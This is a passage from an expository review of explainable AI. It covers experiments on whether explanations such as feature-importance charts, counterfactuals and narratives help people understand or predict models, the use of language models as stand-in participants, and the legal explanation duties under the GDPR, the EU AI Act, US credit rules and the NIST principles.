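One group saw shading in exactly the right place. For three other groups, the researchers moved the shading so that it overlapped with the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The average score was 69% correct with exact shading, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% in the other groups. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between 69% and 62.5% could be due to chance. Of the 51 people who saw exact shading, 23 got at least 80% right, while many of the others did little better than guessing.

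Self-reports suggested much better understanding. With exact shading, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two groups that could barely predict it, 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the shading was exact, but mostly hardly at all when it wasn't. In practice, readers seldom know how faithful an explanation is, so they can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

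Prediction also had limits as a measure. Of the 23 people who predicted well with exact shading, only 12 correctly described the AI's rule. Nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words. Others may have used a wrong rule that usually worked, like the loan officer who relies on postcodes. Asking people to state the rule as well as predict the output helps expose such cases, though short answers can be hard to judge.

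Researchers can also test whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people accurate explanations of simple models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it didn't. Feature-importance charts were among the easiest to understand, but people were also especially likely to read too much into them. Those who did were more confident than those who recognised the limits. Counterfactual explanations were harder to understand but less misleading.

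A true sentence about the loan model could mislead in this way. A refused applicant who hears "A home would have got you the loan" may conclude that the model gives more weight to homes than to jobs. The sentence doesn't imply that, and a test in which the applicant predicts only how owning a home affects the decision wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Better decisions without understanding

Many explanations are supposed to help people make decisions, so some experiments measure those decisions, with mixed results. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found that explanations improved performance, and experiments in which saliency maps helped experts find manufacturing defects and read medical images. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study in which explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the team's performance, and another in which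 people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone.

Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers compare. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. If a study compares people who get advice and explanations with people who get neither, the benefit of the advice will look like a benefit of the explanations.

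Even a real improvement in a person's decisions doesn't show that they understood the model. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI is right in 90. If a persuasive but meaningless explanation makes the doctor accept every recommendation, the doctor will also be right in 90 cases, but will have learned nothing about the model and will repeat all ten of its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to count separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

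Incorrect explanations can also have lasting effects. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, even when they later worked without the AI.

### Experts and lay readers

An expert may know about AI or about the subject of the decision, and each kind of knowledge helps differently. Someone who knows the subject is more likely to notice a wrong explanation. When Morrison and colleagues gave people incorrect explanations of how to identify birds, accuracy fell most among those who knew little about birds. But subject knowledge can also let people predict a model's output without using the explanation, which can make a useless explanation look good.

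People who know about AI are more familiar with the format. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, adding text to charts increased the sense of understanding most among people with the least experience of such explanations. But familiarity doesn't prevent mistakes. The data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues misread the charts, and Truss and colleagues cite a study in which people with and without a background in AI both trusted numbers too much.

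Results from one group may not apply to another. Hase and Bansal recruited students with quantitative training because the explanations involved conditional probabilities. The students' modest gains could be even smaller among loan applicants, who usually get one explanation and no practice.

### Can language models stand in for readers?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as participants instead. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven models to repeat a study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on the model and on conditions such as its memory. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that this work repeated only one study and didn't test whether models rank several explanations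 in the same order as people do. It compares 14 models with the results of five human studies.

In Martens and colleagues' survey, people given a story were better than people given a chart at saying how changes to two features would affect a credit decision. Lukassen and colleagues gave language models a similar test. They changed the three most influential features behind a forecast of electricity use and asked the models whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. The models were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP scores alone and 57.9% of the time when they also had a narrative, a difference that could be due to chance. This result needn't contradict the survey, because a language model may get as much from a table of scores as from prose, while many people don't.

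A language model standing in for a person may also ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The classifiers were wrong on about half of the test inputs, so a language model that always gave the correct label would predict about 50% of their outputs. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% knowing only the task and the category names, which means they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

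The quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference. One classifier used biographies to identify people as dentists, physicians or surgeons. One explanation method linked "dentist" to terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave only academic words such as "professor", which counted against "dentist". The language models scored an average of 71.2% with either method.

Hiding the category names makes it harder to rely on general knowledge, but an explanation can reveal the names. *ConSim*, an earlier version of this test, replaced the names with labels such as "Class 1". If an explanation links that label to surgery, the language model can work out which category it stands for and classify the biographies from general knowledge. Poché and colleagues tried explanations that consisted only of the real category names. These got the highest scores, even though they contained no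 information about how the classifier worked.

Language models can differ from people in other ways. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating the participants accurately.

Another approach is to build human limits into the stand-in. Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote a program that forgets parts of an explanation and weighs accuracy against effort. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy at predicting outputs correlated at 0.91 with their participants' accuracy. But they had fitted the program to those same participants, so the figure doesn't show how well it would predict a new group's performance.

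*ConSim* (2025) presents language-model readers as an approximation that can show where studies with people would be worthwhile. They can also help improve those studies. If a language model passes a test without seeing the explanation, people who know the subject might pass it too, so researchers can replace the questions before recruiting anyone.

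## What do regulators and courts require?

Laws in the European Union and the United States require some organisations to explain decisions in terms that the person affected can use. The rules describe what the explanation must contain or what the person should be able to do with it. They don't include a test of understanding, such as asking an applicant to predict what the model would decide in another case. They rarely mention a technical method, so it is mostly a matter of interpretation whether attribution scores, a counterfactual or a narrative would be enough.

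### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

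Academics argued for years about whether this was a right to have a particular decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. The agency sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the score implied very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining enough. The agency gave no further explanation, and the city council of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court.

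An expert appointed by the court in Vienna said the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

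The judges began with the word "meaningful", which varies between the official language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Polish one for "important", while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the information. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own point of view, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

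They concluded that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. Even if the process is complex, the organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and intelligibly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. This rules out listing every weight in a network, which some philosophers would accept as a valid explanation.

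The judges gave one example of what might be enough. The court in Vienna could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the judges presented it as an option and didn't require it. They did not discuss attribution scores or narratives:

| Kind of explanation | The judgment's own statement | What one can infer from it |
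|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | None | They could show which data mattered, but would need a stated baseline and a plain-language account of what they mean. |
| Counterfactual | A national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible. | A single counterfactual may leave out data that the organisation used. |
| Narrative | None, though any explanation must be concise and intelligible | It could be enough if it described the procedure the organisation actually followed. |

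For the loan model, the explanation "You would have been approved with a home or a steady job" would cover both features the decision depends on. Attribution scores that credited the postcode, or a narrative that gave it as a reason, would not describe the procedure the lender applied.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was short and easy to understand, but it didn't seem consistent with the refusal. The judges held that if the assessment sent to the phone company differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

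A counterfactual that helps someone get a loan may do little to help them contest a refusal. An applicant who is told that a higher income would have led to approval still doesn't know whether the model also used her sex as a reason to refuse her. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. The most useful fact for a challenge may be one that the applicant can't change, such as her sex.

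### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. According to the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for assessing creditworthiness and recruiting staff, except those in the critical infrastructure category.

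The organisation that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply even when the decision isn't solely automated, such as when a loan officer reads a model's score and then decides.

Article 86 doesn't prescribe a format, but its wording suggests that explaining the model alone may not be enough. A list of scores shows what affected the model's output, but not what the officer did with it. A counterfactual about the model has the same limitation, because the officer might have refused the loan even if the model had rated the applicant as lower risk. A short narrative could cover both the model's output and the officer's decision, though each part needs evidence. For example, it could read: "The model rated your application as high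 risk, mainly because of two missed payments. An officer checked the payments with your bank and refused the loan because of them."

It is not entirely clear when people can begin to rely on this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 86 unchanged. The regulation also kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article 86 has no separate starting date, so it has formally applied since then. But the amendments postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. The amendments don't specify how a right that refers to high-risk systems works in the meantime.

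Another provision could delay the right further. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the Act generally applies to the organisations using it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it kept using an old scoring system, though this is an inference from the wording and a court could disagree. Systems intended for public authorities have a deadline of 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

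The European consumer organisation BEUC interprets the right broadly in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that the standard from CK's case also applies to Article 86, and that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the AI Act and complain about it. For example, they might learn that the system used biased data or that nobody supervised it properly. BEUC also wants organisations to explain such decisions without being asked, and asks for official guidelines.

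The argument from the purpose of the right is reasonable, since people can hardly complain about a breach they cannot notice. The argument from wording is weaker. BEUC says both laws use the same phrase, but the GDPR refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved", while Article 86 refers to the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not expressly require an organisation to disclose how it checked its training data.

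Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so other laws, such as the revised Consumer Credit Directive, may take its place in many credit cases. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the directive covers credit assessments that merely involve automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and for a review of the decision.

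### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law takes a narrower approach. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. The reasons must include the principal ones and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quotes the rule. The bureau says the requirement is meant to prevent discrimination and help people correct mistakes or improve their credit status.

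Some reasons for refusing credit are too vague to qualify. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a law firm's summary, explains that a lender can't just refer to its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports the CFPB's position that lenders may not rely on the reasons in the bureau's sample forms unless those reasons accurately and specifically describe the refusal.

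The CFPB circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied the same rule to opaque models. It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, so it is no longer the bureau's current guidance, but the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change.

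Attribution scores suit this duty better than the European ones, because a lender can rank the factors that lowered an applicant's rating and report the largest. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method. It describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other with the average among all applicants. The choice can change the answer:

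| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 15 | 35 |

In this invented example, the applicant is furthest behind on payment history in the first comparison, by 15 points, and on length of employment in the second, by 25. Two lenders with identical scoring systems could lawfully put different reasons first. The reasons differ because the baselines differ, as with Shapley values, and the applicant may never learn which baseline the lender used.

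Under the commentary, a lender may also name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender can write just "length of residence" when the problem was that the applicant had moved too recently. Such a notice can be accurate without telling applicants what the problem was, much as some participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment saw where to look but not what to look for.

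A counterfactual wouldn't always meet the American rule. Suppose a lender refuses someone mainly because of a bankruptcy, but would have approved a loan that was $200 smaller. Telling the applicant to ask for $200 less is accurate and useful, but it omits the principal reason. The lender could include the counterfactual in its notice, but it would still have to mention the bankruptcy. A narrative could satisfy the rule if it stated the principal reasons accurately, but the rule doesn't require one. These conclusions are inferences, because the quoted rule doesn't mention any of these formats.

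### The four NIST principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). The principles are not law. They describe what an explainable system should do, whoever is asking:

| Principle | What it asks of the system |
|---|---|
| Explanation | It provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. |
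| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanations. |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanations correctly reflect why it produced an output, or how it works. |
| Knowledge limits | It operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output. |

The first principle is easy to meet because it doesn't require the explanation to be intelligible or correct. The second principle requires it to be intelligible and the third requires it to be correct, a separation similar to the one Jacovi and Goldberg made between plausibility and faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues recognise that these two requirements can conflict.

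All three formats could meet the first principle. Whether they meet the second depends on the audience, since a chart of scores that suits a data scientist may mean nothing to a borrower. The third requires checking the explanation against the model. A counterfactual about the inputs can be checked by running the model once, but a narrative requires a separate check of each claim.

None of the formats meets the fourth principle by itself. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a system that identifies birds receives a picture of an apple and should report that it can't find a bird. If it named a species instead, it could still produce attribution scores, a counterfactual and a fluent story about its answer, but all of them would distract from the fact that it should not have answered.

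### What the person affected can't check

The three legal duties protect people who are subject to a decision. They want to know whether the decision was based on a mistake, whether it was lawful and what they could do about it. An engineer looking for a fault may need the formula and the activations, and an auditor may need thousands of other people's results. Most of what the expert in Vienna listed would be more useful to an auditor than to CK.

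The Court of Justice did not require the agency to give CK everything on that list. Leaving items out makes the explanation easier to read but harder to verify. CK had reason to be suspicious because her good score contradicted the refusal. Someone who receives a false explanation that fits the decision may not notice that it is false. For example, a company could have told CK that her income was too low without giving her any way to check that the model had used her income.

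Regulators have more power than individuals to check a company's explanation. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The EU's Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also allow the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to give it access to their systems and explain them.
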